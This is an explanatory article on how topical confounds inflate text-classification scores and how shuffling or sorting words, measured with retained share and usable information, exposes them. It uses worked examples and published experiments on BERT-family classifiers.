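# Topical confounds in text classification, and how shuffling or sorting features exposes them

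## What a topical confound is and how it raises a score

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers, the programs that do this, learn from labelled examples. The target property is what a classifier is supposed to detect, such as authorship, veracity or deception. A topical confound is a link in the dataset between the texts' topics and their labels that is not part of the target property. A classifier trained on such data can score well by recognising topics.

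A clear example is native-language identification, which means working out a writer's first language from their English. Its purpose is to find the traces that a first language leaves in style. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a standard neural classifier on Reddit posts and found that it had learned topics. If a post mentioned Sweden, the classifier predicted that the author was a native Swedish speaker. These predictions were often right because Swedes write about Sweden more than other people do. But mentions of Sweden don't help identify a Swede writing about cooking, and they could lead the classifier to mistake a Greek writing about a holiday in Stockholm for a Swede.

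The rule "mentions Sweden, therefore Swedish" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the benchmark (the dataset on which researchers compare classifiers) but fails where the confound is absent. A confound exists in the data whether or not a classifier learns to use it, so a dataset may contain many confounds that never become shortcuts for a given classifier. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts, formalises this distinction. It counts an attribute *a* and a label *y* as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The classifier may then rely on only some of the attributes that meet this condition. A genuine sign of the target property also meets it, so the condition alone cannot show that a correlation is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and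 Confounders* (2024) includes human judgement in its definition. Someone first decides which features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious.

"Confound" has a looser meaning here than in statistics, where a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of a spurious link, and a common cause is only one of them. The label may also produce the cue, as when being Swedish leads people to write about Sweden. Or the way the data are collected may favour certain combinations, as when someone gathers true articles from a newspaper's politics pages and false ones from health blogs. A link of this last kind may not exist outside the dataset.

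### Training, testing and scores

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual way to train and test a classifier. Researchers divide the labelled texts into a training set for the classifier to learn from, a development set for adjusting its settings, and a test set that they keep aside until the end. When texts are scarce, they may use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the results.

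Accuracy is the share of test texts that receive the right label. It misleads when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that discuss its pies; a classifier that answers "not about pie" every time is 99.99% accurate and finds nothing. Precision and recall reveal this failure. Precision is the share of texts labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive texts that the classifier finds. The pie classifier's recall is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two.

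All of these depend on a threshold, the score at which a classifier starts labelling texts positive. Two other measures are based on how the classifier ranks the texts. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof. Average precision summarises how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall grows, so it reflects how free the top of the ranking is of negatives. When positives are rare, a classifier may have a high AUC but low average precision because most of its top-ranked texts are negatives, which is why *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a study predicting complications in patients, reports both.

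A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the value that a classifier with no information would reach. Chance accuracy is 50% when there are two equally common classes. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the class balance, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The area under its precision-recall curve equals the share of positives in the data. F1 can be well above 0.5 even when a classifier doesn't distinguish between the classes. If half the texts are positive, labelling every text positive gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

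### A worked example

Suppose a corpus holds equal numbers of texts by two authors, A and B. A writes about gardening in 90% of texts and chess in the rest, while B writes about chess in 90% and gardening in the rest. A rule that assigns gardening texts to A and chess texts to B is right 90% of the time. On new texts in which both authors write about each topic equally often, the same rule is right 50% of the time, which is chance. If the authors swap topics, so that 90% of A's texts are about chess and 90% of B's are about gardening, it is right 10% of the time. The rule's accuracy is the share of texts on the topic their author mostly wrote about in the original corpus.

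The corpus also contains a cue that does belong to authorship. A tends to write long sentences and B short ones, and sentence length indicates the right author 70% of the time, independently of topic within each author's work. The choice between the two cues matters only when they disagree. In a gardening text with short sentences, for example, topic favours A by odds of 9 to 1 and sentence length favours B by 7 to 3. Because the cues are independent, their odds multiply, so the combined odds for A are 9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7, which makes A almost four times as likely as B. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the topic. The cues disagree in 34% of the corpus, made up of 27% where topic is right and 7% where sentence length is right. A classifier that used sentence length in those texts would fall from 90% accuracy to 70%.

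So the best possible classifier for this corpus scores 90% without basing any decision on the target property. On balanced topics it scores 50%, while a rule using style alone would score 70%. The learning algorithm is not defective, and more texts of the same kind would only confirm the odds. A ranking measure does reflect the style cue slightly, because a classifier that outputs probabilities would rank a gardening text with long sentences above one with short sentences. Its AUC would be 0.94 on the original corpus and 0.60 on balanced topics, still below the 0.70 that style alone would give.

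Real texts contain more than one sign of authorship, and several weak cues together can outweigh a strong one. Suppose there are three style cues, each right 70% of the time and independent of the others. When all three point to the same author, the odds in that author's favor are 343 to 27, or about 12.7 to 1, which outweighs the topic's 9 to 1. The best rule for the original corpus is then to follow topic unless all three style cues contradict it.

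| Decision rule | 90% of texts on the author's usual topic | Topics balanced | Topics reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| One style cue alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Best rule for the original corpus, topic and one style cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Best rule for the original corpus, topic and three style cues | 91% | 66% | 41% |
| Majority of three style cues | 78% | 78% | 78% |

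The two extra cues raise the score by one point on the original corpus and by sixteen points on balanced topics. A reader who sees only the score on the original corpus can hardly tell whether a classifier has learned anything about style.

An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues comes close to this arithmetic with real text. They took 100,000 Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and inserted a token associated with one of the classes into each review. The token agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and in 90% of the other half. A classifier trained normally scored 81.4% on held-out reviews with the same link between token and label, and 11.7% on reviews in which the token always pointed to the wrong class. Reading only the token would have given about 80% and 0%, so the classifier relied almost entirely on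 it. A training method that penalises cues whose strength varies between the two halves reached 67.2% on the reversed reviews, which shows that the reviews contained other usable evidence. The cue was artificial, and the researchers trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model, so the figures show what ordinary training can do with a strong cue but don't estimate the effect of confounds in general.

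Neural networks may rely on the shortcut even more than its predictive value justifies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a simplicity bias, in which networks with several predictive cues available tend to use those that are easy to fit. Words that name a subject are among the easiest cues to fit in text.

Avoiding such words does not necessarily remove the confound. In *Cross-Topic Author Identification*, Zechner studied 481 Swedish novels and other books by 140 authors, using only the frequencies of the ten most common words and punctuation marks, among them the comma and the Swedish for "and". Given one text sample, the method had to pick the sample by the same author out of 100, so chance was 1%. It succeeded 52% of the time when the right answer came from the same book, but only 8% when it came from a different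 book by the same author. August Strindberg, with 64 works, accounted for about three quarters of the same-author pairs; without him the figures were 67% and 20%. Zechner counts every difference between books by the same author as "topic", including genre and level of formality, so subject matter may explain only part of the drop.

### Why a random split gives no warning

A random split puts nearly the same proportion of A's gardening texts in the training and test sets. The link between topic and label is therefore the same in both, and a classifier that relies on topic still scores well. Ten-fold cross-validation has the same problem because all ten test sets come from the same corpus.

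*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the field the term "shortcut learning". Researchers had been describing related failures under separate names, such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but was reduced to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have separated the original pictures, so no test on pictures of the same kind could show which of them the network used.

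Their paper also describes a medical case in which the confound was the source of the data. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. The publisher or forum a text came from can correlate with its label in the same way.

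Random splits are a good way to detect overfitting, which is a different fault from relying on a topical confound. An overfitted classifier has learned peculiarities of its training texts that do not recur in other texts from the same source, such as a misspelling that happens to occur in three of A's texts. Its score is high in training and drops on the test set. A classifier that relies on a topical confound shows no such drop, because the pattern it uses recurs throughout the corpus.

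Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the classifier during training. For example, if a text appears in both sets, the classifier can label it from memory, so overfitting raises the score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a fake-news corpus on which classifiers routinely score above 98% and found that 19.4% of the test documents in a naive random split also occurred verbatim in the training set. A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, where it affected 294 papers. Some writers also use the word for confounds, and Verma counts a publisher's name in the text as a leakage channel. Removing duplicates and splitting the data cleanly stops the first kind of leakage but doesn't remove a topical confound, because A still writes about gardening in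 every part of the corpus.

A random split leaves the texts and the relation between topics and labels unchanged, so detecting a confound requires changing one or the other, for example by shuffling the words in the texts.

### When topic counts as evidence

A benchmark score is useful as an estimate of how well a classifier will perform in deployment. Verma describes when this estimate holds in terms of risk, the probability of a wrong answer. Testing on held-out texts estimates the risk under the benchmark's distribution of texts and labels, which matches the risk in deployment only if the two distributions are approximately the same. For a classifier that uses topic, topics must at least be related to labels in the same way in both. The topic rule has a risk of 0.1 in the gardening and chess corpus, but a risk of 0.5 where the authors share their topics equally. A bigger test set would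 make the estimate of 0.1 more precise but no closer to 0.5.

The same cue can be sound evidence in one task and a confound in another. If the task is to decide whether a research paper concerns epidemiology or embryology, topic is what the classifier should detect. A spam filter may reasonably treat the phrase "online pharmaceutical" as a warning, since what a message sells is part of what makes it spam. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds. The background is a spurious cue if the classifier should judge the bird by its body, but the relevant cue if it should judge by habitat. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

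A topic that reliably predicts the label can still be a confound, depending on what the score is used for. Suppose a company wants to guess the first language of Reddit users, who will keep mentioning their home countries at the same rate as before. Mentions of Sweden are then useful evidence, and the benchmark score is a fair forecast of the company's results. But a linguist would be wrong to cite the same score as proof that Swedish influences people's English, because the classifier could have reached that score by using place names.

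## What shuffling and sorting remove from a text, and what they leave

A bag of words lists the words in a text and their counts but not their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag. Shuffling puts the words of each text in random order, and sorting puts them in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. Both break up the sentences but leave the bag unchanged, so a classifier can still use words like "gardening" and "chess". Researchers compare classification scores on the altered and original texts. If the scores are close, a classifier can do nearly as well without word order.

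### How much information order adds

Information theory gives an exact account of what the two alterations remove. Let T be a text in its original order, B its bag and Y its label. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the text. It is measured in bits, and two equally common classes give one bit. H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The difference between them is the mutual information I(Y;T), the amount that the text reveals about the label. It divides into two parts:

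I(Y;T) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;T|B)

The first part is what the bag reveals, and the second is how much the ordered text reduces the uncertainty of a reader who already knows the bag.

The identity I(Y;T) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;T|B) follows from the definitions I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) and I(Y;T|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|T,B). The text T determines its bag of words B, so H(Y|T,B) = H(Y|T). Adding the two equations cancels H(Y|B) and leaves H(Y) − H(Y|T), which is I(Y;T).

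The same argument works for any function of the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved it in a study of probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. They measured how much a word's context adds to the word itself when labelling its grammatical relation to another word. Compared with a baseline that gave each word one fixed vector, context from the language model BERT accounted for at most 12% of the uncertainty about the relation in any of eleven languages. An equation of this kind doesn't guarantee that the second part is above zero. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, make this point about a similar formula for image models, which they use only to locate where extra evidence would have to be.

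Word order can also add much less information than it contains. Suppose author A writes only about gardening and always puts "however" first in a sentence, while author B writes only about chess and always puts it last. The bag of words already identifies the author, so I(Y;T|B) is zero, even though a classifier that used only the position of "however" would never be wrong. The formula counts information found in both the words and their order as coming from the words. Order also adds little when the words of a text fit together in only one sensible way, because a strong enough model could rebuild the text from its bag.

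### Shuffling, sorting and fixed permutations

A sorted text holds exactly as much information about the label Y as the bag B, because each can be worked out from the other. A shuffled text S holds the same amount, provided each text gets a new random permutation drawn independently of the text and its label. S determines B, so the chain rule for mutual information gives I(Y;S) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;S|B). The last term is zero because the order of S is independent of the label once the bag is known.

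Applying one fixed permutation to every text removes no information. Reversing a reversed text restores the original, so the reversed text contains as much information about its label as the original does. The same is true of any other rearrangement that depends only on the text's length. Pimentel and colleagues state the general rule that processing loses no information when it can be undone. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, grouped reversal with sorting and shuffling because all three preserve the bag of words. Unlike the other two, reversal also keeps the original order recoverable.

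Sorting and shuffling differ in practice even though they keep the same information. Sorting always gives the same result, so one run is enough. It also puts repeated words side by side and "a" near the beginning of every alphabetised English text, and this regularity may help a neural network that reads by position. With shuffled texts, the network has to learn to ignore position, and it may instead memorise accidental orders in its training set.

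Scores on shuffled text vary with the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, so researchers average over several seeds. Shuffling can also leave neighbouring words together in their original order. In a text of n different words, each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs has a 1 in n chance of surviving, so about one pair survives on average, however long the text is. Gupta and colleagues reshuffled each text until no original pair remained, and averaged over five seeds. This removes leftover phrases, but the shuffle is no longer purely random. A two-word text, for example, can only be reversed, which reveals its original order. The effect is slight in long texts. Their results for sorting and shuffling were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on all five datasets.

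Some researchers shuffle blocks of words to keep phrases intact. Comparing the full text with both block-shuffled and fully shuffled versions separates the effect of word order within blocks from the effect of the order of the blocks. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports both kinds of shuffle in a study of how strongly a language model's representations of a passage are coupled with those of the answer that follows. The rise in coupling towards the model's final layers was larger for ordered passages than for fully shuffled ones by 0.228, on a normalised scale. When the researchers shuffled blocks of four tokens (words or pieces of words), the difference from ordered passages was 0.120. Local order may therefore explain about half of the effect, although the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap.

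### Rows and columns of numbers

Some classifiers take as input a sequence of numbers computed from the text instead of its words. One such number is a word's surprisal, which is high when a language model gave the word a low probability. If the surprisals of four successive words are 2, 9, 3 and 8, sorting turns them into 2, 3, 8 and 9. Sorting keeps the distribution of values, including the mean, the spread and the maximum, but removes their original order, so a classifier can no longer detect whether the high values came early or late, or whether high and low values alternated. It also makes the distribution easy to read, because the middle position always holds the median.

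If each token has several numbers, the sequence becomes a table with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Reordering whole rows changes the token order but keeps each token's numbers together, while sorting each column separately also breaks the links between features. In the following example, each pair of numbers gives a word's length in letters and its surprisal.

| Text | Original rows | Whole rows sorted | Each column sorted separately |
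|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 8), (2, 1) | (2, 1), (9, 8) | (2, 1), (9, 8) |
| Q | (9, 1), (2, 8) | (2, 8), (9, 1) | (2, 1), (9, 8) |

In text P the long word is the surprising one, and in text Q the short word is. A classifier can still use this difference after a row-wise sort, but not after a column-wise sort, which makes the two texts identical. If a score holds after the row-wise sort but drops after the column-wise one, it depended on the link between length and surprisal, not on word order. A researcher who ran only the column-wise sort could mistake the drop for an effect of order.

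Many sorting programs leave rows with equal keys in their original order, so a row-wise sort by word length alone would preserve the original order among all the four-letter words. Using the remaining columns to break ties avoids this.

It also matters whether the shuffle comes before or after the features are computed. A language model usually computes a word's surprisal from the words before it, so the value still reflects the original context if it is moved later. Shuffling the words first would change the surprisals.

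### Altering only the test texts, or retraining as well

Test-time ablation alters the inputs of a classifier trained on intact texts to measure how much that classifier depends on what the alteration removed. Retrained ablation alters both the training and test texts and trains a new classifier on them, which shows how well a classifier of the same kind can do without the removed information.

A drop in a test-time score is hard to interpret because the classifier may have relied on word order, or the strange input may have disrupted it in some other way. Reversal shows how large the second effect can be. Gupta and colleagues altered the inputs of classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. Reversal changed more predictions than shuffling on all five datasets, although reversal preserves the information in word order and shuffling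 removes it. A test-time score that holds up is easier to interpret, since the classifier reached the same accuracy without the original order.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, compared the two designs directly. They trained language models from scratch on Wikipedia to predict the next word, and altered a 512-token stretch before the more recent, intact context. They then calculated how much of the benefit of those 512 tokens each alteration removed. In the retrained design, shuffling all the words removed 41% of the benefit for the first 256 tokens after the altered stretch, and 84% for the next 256. Shuffling blocks of three words removed 31% and 50%.

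Results differed most between the designs when words were deleted. Models trained on contexts containing only nouns lost just 20% of the benefit over the first 256 tokens. Over the next 256, models that saw only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted slightly better than models with the full context. But the same kinds of deletion made predictions considerably worse when O'Connor and Andreas applied them to a model trained on intact text. Since models trained without the missing words could manage without them, most of this damage came from unfamiliar input. They caution that results for next-word prediction may not carry over to other tasks.

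Retraining has a different weakness. It tests a new classifier instead of the one with the suspicious score, and the new one may use cues in the bag of words that the original didn't. In the example where both topic and the position of "however" identify the author, the original classifier might use only the position. A classifier retrained on shuffled texts would use topic instead and still score 100%. Shuffling at test time would expose the difference, because the original classifier's score would drop.

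Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, checked for such a cue by retraining. They were studying garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a first interpretation they later have to revise. They fed each sentence to RoBERTa one word at a time and recorded the change in the model's representation at each step as a vector of 768 numbers. A small neural network that read these vectors in order distinguished garden-path sentences from matched unambiguous ones with about 98.5% accuracy. But the unambiguous versions often contained the word "that", and the network might have been detecting that word. They reasoned that this cue would survive a shuffle because it doesn't depend on order, so they shuffled the order of the vectors within each sentence, leaving each vector intact, and trained 100 new networks. These averaged about 56% accuracy.

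The result is good evidence that the first network depended on order, but weaker evidence that no usable cue remained in the shuffled vectors, because the new networks quickly overfitted their training data. A classifier designed to ignore order, for example by averaging the vectors, might have scored higher.

### The retained share

Dividing the altered score by the intact score gives a misleading impression of how much survives, because part of every score is available by guessing. The retained share leaves that part out:

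retained share = (altered score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Suppose authors A and B each wrote half of a corpus. In half of each author's texts, a topical word identifies the author, "gardening" for A and "chess" for B. The other texts contain no such word, and the authors differ only in where they put "however". A writes "However, it rained" and B writes "It rained, however". A classifier that learns both cues is right every time. If we shuffle the words within each text and retrain the classifier, it still gets every text with a topical word right, but it has to guess on the others and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 75%.

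The ratio of the two scores is also 75%, which suggests that three quarters of the performance doesn't need order. The retained share is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 50%, which matches both the way the corpus was built and the information formula. The full text provides one bit about the author, the bag provides half a bit on average, and order adds the other half.

The two measures usually differ, but they agree here because every cue in this corpus is either perfect or absent. With two equally common classes, 90% accuracy is 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while a cue that is right 90% of the time provides only 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information. A retained share calculated from accuracy therefore isn't the fraction of the information that survives.

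The retained share also depends on the chance level. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the retained share is 75% with two equally common classes but 87.5% with ten. Researchers can calculate chance from the class proportions or estimate it by shuffling the labels among the texts, which is different from shuffling the words. The retained share is unreliable when the intact score is close to chance. With two equally common classes, scores of 55% and 53% give a retained share of 60%, but on 1,000 test texts each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling error can also push the share below zero or above 100%.

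For Storer and Zimmerman's networks, with chance at 50%, the retained share is about 12%. O'Connor and Andreas measure the share removed, and they calculate it from the models' prediction loss instead of accuracy. Shuffling removed 84%, which corresponds to a retained share of 16%.

### Information that a classifier can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the original, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't. They proposed a measure that depends on V, the set of models available to the reader. It is now usually called V-usable information:

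I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any model in V can achieve, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label after reading the input X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the input is empty. If V contains every possible function, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) equals ordinary mutual information. To estimate this difference, a researcher trains one model on the texts and another of the same type on empty inputs, then subtracts the first model's loss on held-out texts from the second's. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the error of this estimate, which are tighter for larger datasets and simpler sets of models.

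Processing a text can increase its usable information, as decryption does, or reduce it without destroying any information. A reversed text contains as much information as the original in principle, but a language model trained on ordinary English may extract less from it. Likewise, a sorted text and a shuffled one may differ in usable information even though they are equally informative in principle. If a classifier scores differently on the two, the difference comes from how much it can extract from each.

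Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the measure to shuffled inputs from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words within each sentence, so a model could still tell which words belonged to the premise. For BERT, the usable information fell from 1.188 to 1.130 bits for entailment, from 1.064 to 0.984 for neutral pairs and from 1.309 to 1.224 for contradiction. Between 92% and 95% of the usable information remained after shuffling, even though the task is meant to test what sentences imply.

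These are averages, and individual pairs can differ. In one pair, the premise described children running around a pole, and the hypothesis described them fighting outside. BERT gave the correct label a higher probability, relative to the empty-input model, when the words were shuffled than when they were in order.

The usable information that word order adds can also be estimated, but subtracting the bag's figure from the text's is unreliable because the result may be negative if the bag is easier for the model to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a model given only a baseline input with one given both the baseline and the full input. For word order, the baseline would be the bag and the full input would be the text. The second model can ignore the text if it doesn't help, so the true difference can't be negative, and it is positive only if the text supplies something the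 model couldn't get from the bag.

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a pass-or-fail test. They call a feature of the input sufficient if the full input adds less to it than their tolerance of 0.01 bits. A bag of words could be sufficient in this sense even if word order was also informative, as in the corpus where both topic and "however" identify the author.

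### Limits on what the scores can establish

If a classifier's score stays about the same after shuffling, the task doesn't need word order, but the classifier isn't necessarily using topic. Shuffling keeps the topical words, but it also keeps function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, spelling mistakes and the length of the text, any of which may be sound evidence of authorship. For example, an author who uses "whilst" more than other people will still do so in a shuffled text. Finding out whether the classifier relies on topic or on these other features takes a further test, such as training a classifier on function words alone.

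Topical words may also be legitimate evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone contained 0.563. Shuffling keeps the words, so it would leave nearly all of this information in place. They consider the result both desirable and undesirable, since offensive words should help to predict hate speech but shouldn't be almost enough to identify it. Gupta and colleagues argue that no label applies to a meaningless string of words, so a reliable classifier should respond to one at random and with low confidence. That is reasonable to expect of a system meant to understand sentences. But a string that is meaningless to a reader can still be informative about the label of the text it came from, and a classifier that uses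 this information isn't necessarily using a confound.

A high retrained score also does not prove that the original classifier ignored order. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a parallel case. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on SNLI, so a classifier given both sentences could ignore the premise. The researchers edited examples so that a hypothesis-only classifier would fail. The full classifiers still got most of them right, which showed that they had learned to use the premise even though the hypothesis alone was often enough in the original dataset.

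A drop in the score after shuffling doesn't rule out topical confounds either. In the corpus with "however", accuracy drops by 25 points even though a topical word decides half of the texts. A confound can also depend on word order. If the true articles in a fake-news corpus come from an agency that opens every report with a city and a date, while the false ones mention cities and dates anywhere, the opening reveals the publisher. Shuffling removes both this cue and any genuine signs of falsehood that depend on order, so the drop in the score doesn't show which the classifier was using.

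Even a score at chance rules out only cues that the retrained classifier could have found in the bags. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed the corresponding problem for classifiers that see only part of the input. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words determined the label only in combination. A classifier given both sentences could score 100% by learning the code, but one given a single sentence couldn't detect the code.

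The unmodified data showed a similar pattern. A hypothesis-only classifier was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", neither of which would have looked suspicious by itself. Adding the noun led the classifier to the correct answer, contradiction, and the most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras.

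## Experiments that shuffle or sort the words of a text

In 2020 and 2021, several research groups scrambled the inputs of classifiers based on BERT and its successors. To make such a classifier, researchers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text by hiding some of the words and training it to predict them. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. By 2020, these classifiers scored higher than people on GLUE, a collection of nine tests of English language understanding, and the groups wanted to know whether word order contributed to those scores. Their experiments show how much of its score a classifier can keep without word order, and how hard it is to explain why, although the groups weren't looking for topical confounds.

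### Sorted, reversed and shuffled sentences

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets. Two of them, SNLI and MNLI, have the same kind of sentence pairs and the same three labels. In QQP the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same, in MRPC whether two sentences do, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then took texts that the classifier hadn't seen in training and sorted the words alphabetically, reversed them or shuffled them, leaving the final punctuation mark in place. If an example had two texts, they altered only one. They measured agreement, the share of examples that received the same label before and after the change, whether or not the label was right.

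In one MNLI example, the premise is that a review of some history calls for a few crucial distinctions. The hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", and RoBERTa correctly predicted entailment with probability 0.99. Sorting turned the hypothesis into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa still predicted entailment, with probability 0.97.

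| Dataset | Agreement after sorting | After reversing | After shuffling | Agreement expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.1% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 33.3% |
| SNLI | 82.6% | 75.1% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| QQP | 88.3% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 50% |
| MRPC | 81.1% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 50% |
| SST-2 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 50% |

Correcting for chance changes the ranking of the datasets. If we apply the retained-share formula to agreement, sorting leaves 77% on QQP, 74% on SNLI, 69% on MNLI, 67% on SST-2 and 62% on MRPC. SST-2 has a higher raw figure than MNLI only because chance agreement is higher with two possible labels than with three. The classifiers were also nearly as confident on sorted text. On sorted MNLI hypotheses, they gave the chosen label an average probability of about 95%, compared with 98% on the originals.

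Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to do the inference task on 450 altered examples, reconstructing the sentences as best they could. The workers chose the right label 35% of the time, close to chance, compared with 77% for unaltered examples. The altered examples covered nine kinds of alteration, so the 35% doesn't measure the effect of shuffling alone. Some alterations deleted half of a sentence's words or replaced the whole sentence with a single word, which no reader could undo.

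In another experiment, they trained classifiers only on shuffled text and tested them on ordinary sentences. On MNLI, a classifier trained this way reached about 97% of the accuracy of one trained normally. The classifier could therefore learn most of the task from labelled examples whose words were out of order, although RoBERTa had already seen plenty of ordered text in pretraining.

The classifiers could have learned to detect the scrambling. When Gupta and colleagues added "invalid" as an extra label and trained on altered examples, the MNLI classifier recognised 97.1% of altered inputs, while its accuracy on ordinary ones fell only from 87.3% to 85.4%. The model had access to word order but made little use of it after ordinary training. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector.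 The vectors contained information about word order, but the classifiers built on them hardly used it. The classifiers' accuracy on shuffled texts dropped significantly but stayed well above chance.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested a large version of RoBERTa on 100 random permutations of each MNLI example, shuffling premise and hypothesis separately so that no word kept its place. For 98.7% of the examples, the classifier labeled at least one of the 100 permutations correctly. This figure can't be compared with the classifier's 90.6% accuracy on ordered text, because a program that guessed at random among the three labels would also label at least one of 100 permutations correctly with a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 1.

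Their other measures are more informative. When RoBERTa labelled an example correctly in its original order, it also labelled 70.7% of the permutations correctly. When it got the original wrong but at least one permutation right, it labelled 38.3% of the permutations correctly. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on randomly permuted pairs and a retained share of about 59%. This is lower than the agreement that Gupta and colleagues measured, as expected when both sentences are shuffled instead of one. A classifier that used only the bag of words would give every permutation the same label as the original, so RoBERTa did respond to order. InferSent, an older network, was closer to a bag-of-words classifier, scoring 84.2% on the measure where RoBERTa scored 70.7%.

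Sinha and colleagues also had two experts label 200 permuted examples. They scored 58% and 38%, and chance was about 33%. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same examples, but only because the researchers had chosen permutations that it labelled correctly. The experts' scores show that people find the task hard, but comparing people with RoBERTa would require a random sample of permutations.

### Six GLUE tasks, with grammar as a control

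Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, compared six GLUE tasks that have two labels each. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a more compact relative, ALBERT, on every task. For each classifier they kept only the examples that it labelled correctly, then discarded some from the larger class until the two classes were equal. The intact score was therefore 100% and chance was 50%. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, left the rest of the input alone, and averaged over ten shuffles and the three models. Their measure of word-order sensitivity is

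s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling, in per cent. It is 0 if every prediction stays right and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. With an intact score of 100%, the retained share is (p − 50) / (100 − 50), so the two measures add up to 1.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 89.4% | 0.21 | 79% |
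| SST-2 | Is a sentence positive or negative? | 84.0% | 0.32 | 68% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.32 | 68% |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 83.2% | 0.34 | 66% |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 75.7% | 0.49 | 51% |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.99 | 1% |

Shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words raised accuracy to 95.3% on QNLI and 85.2% on RTE, so some of the drop in accuracy came from breaking up short phrases.

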